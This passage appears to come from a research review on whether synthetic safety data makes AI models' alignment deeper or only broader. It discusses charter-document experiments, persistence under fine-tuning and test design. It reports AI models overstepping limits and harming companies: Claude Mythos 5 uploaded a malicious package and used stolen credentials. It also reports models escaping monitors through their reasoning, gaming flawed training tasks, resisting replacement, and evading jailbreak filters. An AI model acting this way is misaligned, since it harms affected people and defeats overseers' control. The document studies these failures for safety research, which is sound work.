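| Charter, 190 million tokens | 13% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 17% | 89% | 94% | 99% |

Using fifty times as many charter documents made almost no difference in any column, although the model with 20 million tokens had a slightly different training recipe. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples had a much larger effect. When every example followed the charter, even the control model learned to follow it almost perfectly, and the documents added nothing.

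More charter documents made a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, follow the charter more often when fine-tuning was ambiguous, but did little to make that behavior survive conflicting data. Going from 1 million to 50 million tokens of documents raised its charter-following rate from 18% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning, but only from 7% to 9% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were profit-seeking. An even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, showed no effect from the documents at any amount tested.

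Most of these figures come from a single training run. Gemma 3 27B's control models, which were trained without charter documents, followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, depending on how much ordinary text they had trained on. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the fall from 90% to 13% is too large to attribute to chance.

### Clauses that fine-tuning never demonstrated

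Document training is most attractive for behaviour that a developer can't demonstrate. A developer might demonstrate refusals to break into a neighbour's wifi and rely on documents to teach a model to leave a colleague's password alone. To test a similar case, the researchers fine-tuned on examples that always followed the charter, but two of its clauses, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided the outcome. The documents covered all seven clauses.

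On the two clauses missing from the fine-tuning data, charter documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. The models generalised beyond that data, but not dependably, since even GLM-4.5-Air followed the missing clauses only about half the time. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly.

About half of the documents worked through a specific case, so the models had in effect seen demonstrations of the two missing clauses during midtraining. When the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions of the same clauses, the gain shrank by "a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B. The wording leaves it unclear whether these figures are the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained.

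A related test on Gemma 3 12B is easier to interpret. After training on 50 million tokens of the usual documents and then ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control. With the same amount of text but no worked cases for any clause, the rate was 37%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on worked cases. Much of the apparent learning from descriptions may have been learning from examples presented in document form.

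Fine-tuning on some rules can also make a model worse at following others. In a second setting, the researchers wrote documents about an invented programming language called Python 4. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and omitted four others, such as writing AND in capitals. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the omitted rules in 75% of test problems that called for them. After 1,024 examples, that fell to 50%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%. Python 4 tests knowledge of a language, not values, but a model fine-tuned on only some of a constitution's principles could similarly get worse at following the rest.

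### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments

The researchers also replaced the final fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct assignments. The training assignments were again ambiguous, so either rule could earn the full reward. This experiment needed a model that could reason, so they calculated the parameter changes that midtraining had made to a base model, Gemma 4 26B, and added them to the finished assistant.

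After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points over the control. After supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of assignments, the gain was 34 points in the paper's text but 20 in its full table of results. The control model already favoured profit, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that habit because favouring profit earned full marks.

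When the model reasoned in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and used it to narrow down the crews, but then picked the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some clauses or was ignoring them.

### How far this applies to commercial models

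Commercial post-training is much longer than the version tested here. The instruction training used 100 million tokens, a tenth of the post-training text for the open model OLMo 3, and left out reasoning training and RLHF. A longer process could reinforce the values in the documents if it rewarded them, or erode them further. Baines and colleagues based their method on published work and expect leading developers to have more effective methods.

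The final fine-tuning trained only an adapter, leaving the parameters that encoded the charter unchanged. This might help explain why the model could still recite a charter it no longer followed. The researchers did not compare adapter training with fine-tuning all the parameters.

The bare replies could also have given the model too little reason to connect the task with the clerks in the documents. The researchers tested this by adding phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online" in one version and a sign-off that mentioned the charter in another. Neither had a strong effect. Reminding the finished model that it was a dispatcher did not help much either, but giving it the charter's full text did.

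Real values such as honesty and kindness are already common in pretraining text, so they might be harder to dislodge than an invented charter. On the other hand, documents about an invented charter compete with few existing beliefs, which should make them more effective.

The researchers' other experiments include a more realistic comparison. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on the email agent facing replacement, but changed some of the fine-tuning replies to contradict the spec. These are the misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-32B, which started at 67%:

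| Replies that contradict the spec | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | not given | 67% |

With 2% conflicting replies, the document-trained model became much worse, but its advantage over the model trained without documents only fell from 38 points to 34. In the crew experiment, almost the whole advantage disappeared. One likely reason for the difference is that the remaining 98% of replies here supported the spec, whereas in the crew experiment they supported neither rule. The model without documents was also close to its original misalignment rate of 67%, so it had little room to get worse. Qwen3-32B was more resistant to conflicting data and returned to its original misalignment rate only when 80% of the replies contradicted the spec.

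The researchers repeated the cheese experiment too, on six models with documents about two different values. If documents change what a model learns from later examples, their effect should be larger when the examples follow:

(both − examples only) − (documents only − neither) > 0

Each term is the model's score for the value after that combination of training. The result was clearly above zero in six of the twelve cases, marginally above zero in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents by themselves often influenced values, but their effect on what models learned from the cheese conversations was small and inconsistent.

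### Other studies of later training

Document training has held up better against unrelated training, which is a milder test than conflicting data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further trained two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues. One had been trained on documents and then conversations, and the other only on conversations. The further training used harmless instructions with Qwen-generated answers. At the worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment tests, compared with 39% for the version with them. This is direct evidence that documents can make safe behaviour more persistent, though it comes from one training run for each version.

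Some kinds of behaviour may survive further training better than others. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry-education examples. All the models followed the constitution less well afterwards, but those trained on comments about its values from the start of pretraining still followed it better than the rest. The comments did not clearly protect refusals. The attack success rate on plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

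Brazilek and Tidmarsh's small model lost the whole benefit after unrelated training, and in OpenAI's experiment the effect tended to fade during reasoning training. Scores on all but one of OpenAI's chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents a model had trained on, and that improvement mattered more than the choice of documents. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That explanation is less likely because results in the crew experiment were flat between 190 million and 1 billion tokens, although the documents and models were different.

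Anthropic, by contrast, found that gains from documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour. Baines and colleagues also cite *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026), which found benefits in several settings but weaker benefits when models had to resist active pressure or conflicting training.

Later training may accidentally teach bad behaviour, for example when a model finds a way to cheat in a coding task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to limit the damage by adding training documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, so that learning to cheat would not also teach a model that it was bad in general. The trained models spoke favourably of cheating, as intended, but they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat. Telling the models during reinforcement learning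 that cheating was acceptable prevented this. The researchers conclude that documents can reliably create new associations but do not easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by creating a new association between an invented token and misbehavior. They added the token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice about health, money and sport, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. Its average misalignment on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the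 other model.

However, adding the words "in quarantine mode" to the test prompt, without the token, raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. The method also worked less well on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Telling a model during fine-tuning that it was meant to give harmful advice worked at least as well.

More documents eventually made the results worse. In a separate series of training runs, 10 million tokens had little effect. The rates were lowest at 300 million tokens, with dangerous advice at 26% and broader misalignment at 19%, and rose to 38% and 26% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn the misbehaviour in such documents more readily than the condition attached to it, so with enough repetition the examples begin to outweigh the statement that they apply only in one mode.

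## How to tell broader coverage from deeper training

In the crew experiment, a model's endorsement of its charter was misleading because the model had mostly stopped following it. A low harmful-response rate can also mislead, because a model can reach it by learning to respond safely to many kinds of request without its safety becoming any harder to undo. To tell broader coverage from deeper training, a developer needs several measurements on models that started out the same.

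### Four measurements

Suppose a developer wants to know whether 100,000 model-written safety examples make a model's safety deeper than 10,000 do. They make three copies of one checkpoint, train one copy on each dataset, and give the third no safety training, as a control. They then choose a snapshot from each of the two training runs so that both models have the same harmful-response rate on ordinary harmful prompts and about the same over-refusal. Without this matching, a model that was just safer on everything would seem to have deeper safety.

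The developer then measures how often each model behaves harmfully:

1. **On familiar prompts.** These are new requests of the kinds in the training data, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They test coverage.
2. **In unfamiliar situations.** The model might come across a colleague's password while looking for an invoice. These situations test far generalisation.
3. **Later in a reply.** The developer supplies 5, 20, 100 or 500 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. This tests token depth.
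4. **After a fixed dose of further training.** All the models, including the control, train on the same new examples with the same settings, and the developer repeats the test on familiar prompts. This tests persistence.

Every model has to get the same dose of harmful training because a few steps can greatly change the result. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-Chat's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and to 87.9% after six. A test that stopped at two steps would have made the model's safety look fairly persistent, so measuring at several points is better than measuring only at the end.

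The content of the dose also matters. Document training held up fairly well against unrelated instructions in one study, but a small share of conflicting examples overrode it in the crew experiment. A thorough test would use one harmless dose and one that contradicts the safety training.

### A worked example

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, start from the same checkpoint and train on different safety data. The checkpoint responds harmfully to 40% of familiar prompts, and each trained model responds harmfully to 2%.

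| Model | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar situations | Familiar prompts after further training | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| C | 2% | 5% | 38% | 5% |

The last column is the share of the improvement on familiar prompts that survives further training:

gain kept = (u₂ − m₂) / (u₁ − m₁)

Here u is the control's harmful-response rate and m is the safety-trained model's, with subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after the further training. If the control stays at 40%, A and C keep (40 − 38) / (40 − 2), or about 5%, and B keeps (40 − 12) / (40 − 2), or about 74%.

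A mostly gained coverage. The evidence for deeper training is strongest for B, because much of its safe behaviour carried over to new situations and most of it lasted. C did best in unfamiliar situations, but its improvement on familiar prompts almost disappeared.

Whether B or C is better depends on how the model will be used. A company that runs the model on its own servers and never retrains it might prefer C. B is the safer choice if anyone can download and fine-tune the model. A developer who tested only familiar prompts could not have told the three models apart.

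The table leaves out token depth. If B behaved harmfully in 35% of cases after the developer supplied 20 harmful tokens, its safety would be persistent but not deep in that sense. The developer might then add recovery examples instead of more refusals.

### Why the control matters

Further training can make a model less safe even if it never had the extra safety training. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured this on three chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training with DPO, then fine-tuned both copies on harmless general instructions. These are average attack success rates for AIM, a well-known jailbreak prompt:

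| Model | Before harmless fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added safety training | 41.1% | 73.5% |
| With the added safety training | 2.7% | 43.6% |

The gap between the safety-trained and untreated models was 38.4 points before the fine-tuning and 29.9 points after it, so by the formula the safety-trained models kept 78% of the gain. The safety training seems to have been wiped out only if they are compared with the untreated models at the start, which were slightly better. The untreated models also got much worse during the fine-tuning.

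That figure shouldn't reassure anyone who uses the model, since the attack still worked 43.6% of the time. It also depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. In relative terms, the attack was about 15 times less likely to succeed against the safety-trained models before the fine-tuning, but only 1.7 times less likely afterwards. A developer should therefore publish all four success rates along with the share of the gain kept.

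Over-refusal also needs to be measured before and after fine-tuning. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, harmless fine-tuning lowered it from 27.7% to 17.5% in the safety-trained models and from 20.5% to 16.9% in the others. Some of the lost protection may therefore have been a general tendency to refuse.

### Measurements in the nine cases

The table shows which measurements researchers made in each case. "No" means that the experiments described so far did not include it.

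| Case | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar situations | Later in a reply | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refusals in Llama-2-Chat and Gemma | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's deliberative alignment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety reasoning copied from larger models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-written safety responses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
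| Test-like scenarios and ethical advice for Claude | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Documents about a constitution or spec | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety text in pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charter and profit experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Safety text in pretraining has a "yes" in every column, but those results come from several teams that used different models and data. Maini and colleagues measured persistence, for example, while Li, Tang and colleagues tested the same released model with harmful openings. Nobody made all four measurements on a pair of models that differed only in the amount of synthetic safety data. Baines and colleagues came fairly close by varying the amount of document text and measuring what survived conflicting examples, but they did not test token depth.

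### Test data that resembles training data

A supposedly unfamiliar test may resemble scenarios the model was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios like their honeypots because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Removing duplicates between training and test sets isn't enough to tell deeper training from broader coverage. Pathmanathan and Huang report no overlap between their training prompts and their three test sets, but the training prompts and the tests both consist largely of harmful requests and jailbreaks. A student model that has learned to refuse to give instructions for getting into a wifi network may pass a differently worded test on the same subject without having generalised far.

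One remedy is to set aside a whole kind of situation, such as everything that involves finding passwords, before generating any training data. People who haven't seen the training data should write the test. Published tests can also end up in pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario.

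A developer could also measure the resemblance. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, with only 50 or 100 active at a time. It records which features are active at the end of each test question and combines them into one set for the whole test. If two tests activate mostly the same features, they probably measure similar abilities.

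The same comparison could work for training and test prompts:

overlap = (features active in both sets) / (features active in the test set)

If the test prompts activate 400 features and the training prompts also activate 360 of them, the overlap is 90%, so the test is probably not very new. An overlap of 40% would be better evidence that the test is new. But a very large training set might activate nearly every feature, so the developer should compare samples of equal size. Some features may also reflect the format of a prompt, such as the presence of tools, rather than the moral problem in it.

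### More data and more training steps

A larger dataset usually means more training. If a model sees every example once, 100,000 examples produce ten times as many parameter updates as 10,000 at the same batch size. The model trained on the larger dataset might then perform better because of the extra updates, even if the extra examples added nothing new.

Guan and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO resisted a jailbreak better as the number of training pairs grew. A result like this can show the value of additional examples only if the number of updates stays fixed. Three training runs would separate the two effects:

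| Run | Different examples | Passes through the data | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Small, repeated | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Large | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of extra training on the same examples, and comparing the last two shows the effect of using new examples instead of repeated ones. If the repeated run does as well as the large one on all four measurements, the developer could have avoided generating another 90,000 examples.

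Comparisons between kinds of data need a similar check. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their own comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts. A stricter check would also match the number of tokens, because careful explanations tend to be longer than plain refusals.

### Models that recognise tests

In OpenAI's tests for covert behaviour, models behaved better when they thought they were in a test. Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

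In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. So recognising a test can lower or raise the measured rate of bad behaviour, depending on whether the model treats the test as a reason to be careful or as permission to misbehave. The models were right that the situation was fake, so it is hard to know what the rates imply for real systems.

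A developer can partly address this by varying the evidence that a situation is real. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing what it had seen. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same approach would work for the unfamiliar situations in the four-part test. If one model is safer than another only in the versions that look staged, the difference probably comes from recognising the test.

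Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to measure how often it recognises one. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's written statements as evidence that Claude believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks this claim was too strong and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

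### One guard model as filter and judge

Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard as a filter, a reward model and a judge, partly because it had classified responses better than GPT-4 and was cheap to run many times. But even a guard model that is accurate overall can distort a comparison between models if it consistently misses certain harmful responses.

Suppose two models both answer 10% of prompts harmfully. The first gives plain instructions, and the guard catches 90% of them. The second learned from examples that the guard had filtered, and it puts its harmful instructions in stories. The guard catches only 30% of those. The measured rates of harmful answers would be 9% and 3%, although the true rate is 10% for both models.

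The final judge should therefore come from a different developer than the guard used in training. People should also label a sample of each model's replies, including some that both the guard and the judge called safe. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal the problem in this example, because the judge's accuracy differs between the two models.

A model's reasoning can also sway judges that read it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. After the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

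Hiding the reasoning can also make monitoring worse. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned it. A developer could score every transcript both with and without the reasoning and have people check the cases where the scores differ.

### Scores near zero

Two models can look the same because a test is too easy for both. Anthropic tested eight Claude models in a simulation of a situation like the July 2026 security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. None of the eight attacked it in any run. In a simulation of Anthropic's own security exercise, the same models did something severely harmful in 12% to 82% of runs, depending on the model. A version of Claude that had learned to exploit flawed training tasks did attack in 38% of runs of the Hugging Face test, so that test could detect a very badly trained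 model, but it could not rank the other eight.

Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of p = 6% and n = 50 runs, the chance of seeing no failures is about 4.5%. So 50 runs without a failure can't rule out a lower rate, such as 5%.

Small differences near zero also take many runs to detect. A developer needs about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 2% at the usual standard for statistical significance, but only about 80 to detect the difference between 12% and 30%. In the worked example, A and B are therefore much easier to distinguish in unfamiliar situations than on familiar prompts, where any of the 2% rates could really be 1% or 3%.

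The remedy is to make the test harder until the control model fails often, then use that version for every model. For jailbreaks, a developer can also count how many prompts get at least one harmful reply in several attempts. But testing the same trained model more times doesn't account for differences between training runs, and even the control models in the crew experiment varied considerably. Developers should therefore do at least three training runs on each dataset.

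### Two versions of Claude Mythos 5

Outside events can reveal failures that no benchmark anticipated. They also help check whether a company has trained its models to do well only on the tests it reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says this is hard to tell from the outside. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

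The assessment includes a comparison that loosely resembles the four-part test. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from one checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning. One version kept a set of alignment environments, which are training tasks that reward appropriate behaviour. For example, a legitimate restriction might make a task impossible, and the model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the restriction. The other version left these environments out and became the released model.

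At the time, the released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable. After the incidents, Anthropic compared the versions on 12 new scenarios that tested biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. Another model scored the transcripts from 1 to 10, with 1 the best:

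| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | about 5.2 |
| With more alignment environments | about 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | about 4.1 |

Two models with similar scores on the usual tests therefore differed clearly on a new one, as A and C do in the worked example. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake. But it had chosen the 12 scenarios because Mythos 5 and other released models had reasoned in biased ways on them. That choice could make the released version look worse than it would on scenarios chosen in advance.

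The comparison also doesn't isolate synthetic safety data, because the versions differed in their reinforcement learning tasks, not in how many model-written examples they had trained on. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might have made it less willing to stop and check. Anthropic doesn't report token depth for either version, or how well the difference survived later training.

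The incidents are even harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their methods, including advice data and documents about the constitution, to improve its models since Claude Opus 4.5. The incidents are good evidence that the whole training process left gaps in an unfamiliar setting. But there is no version of Mythos 5 trained without synthetic safety data to compare it with, so we can't tell whether that data improved the model's conduct or whether more of it would have prevented the attack. Newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulation runs, down from 82%, but Anthropic had also changed many other parts of their training.

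### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models as a whole posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It thought the evidence in the risk report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

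This kind of risk rating can't distinguish broad training from deep training. If neither A nor B is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, both pose a low risk, even though B would stay safe under much more pressure. The rating could also change when a company releases a more capable model trained on the same safety data.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. By September, Anthropic and METR had signed a separate agreement that gives METR much wider access, including to transcripts and staff, to investigate the security incidents. To find out what synthetic safety data contributed, METR would also need models that Anthropic had trained identically except for the amount of that data.
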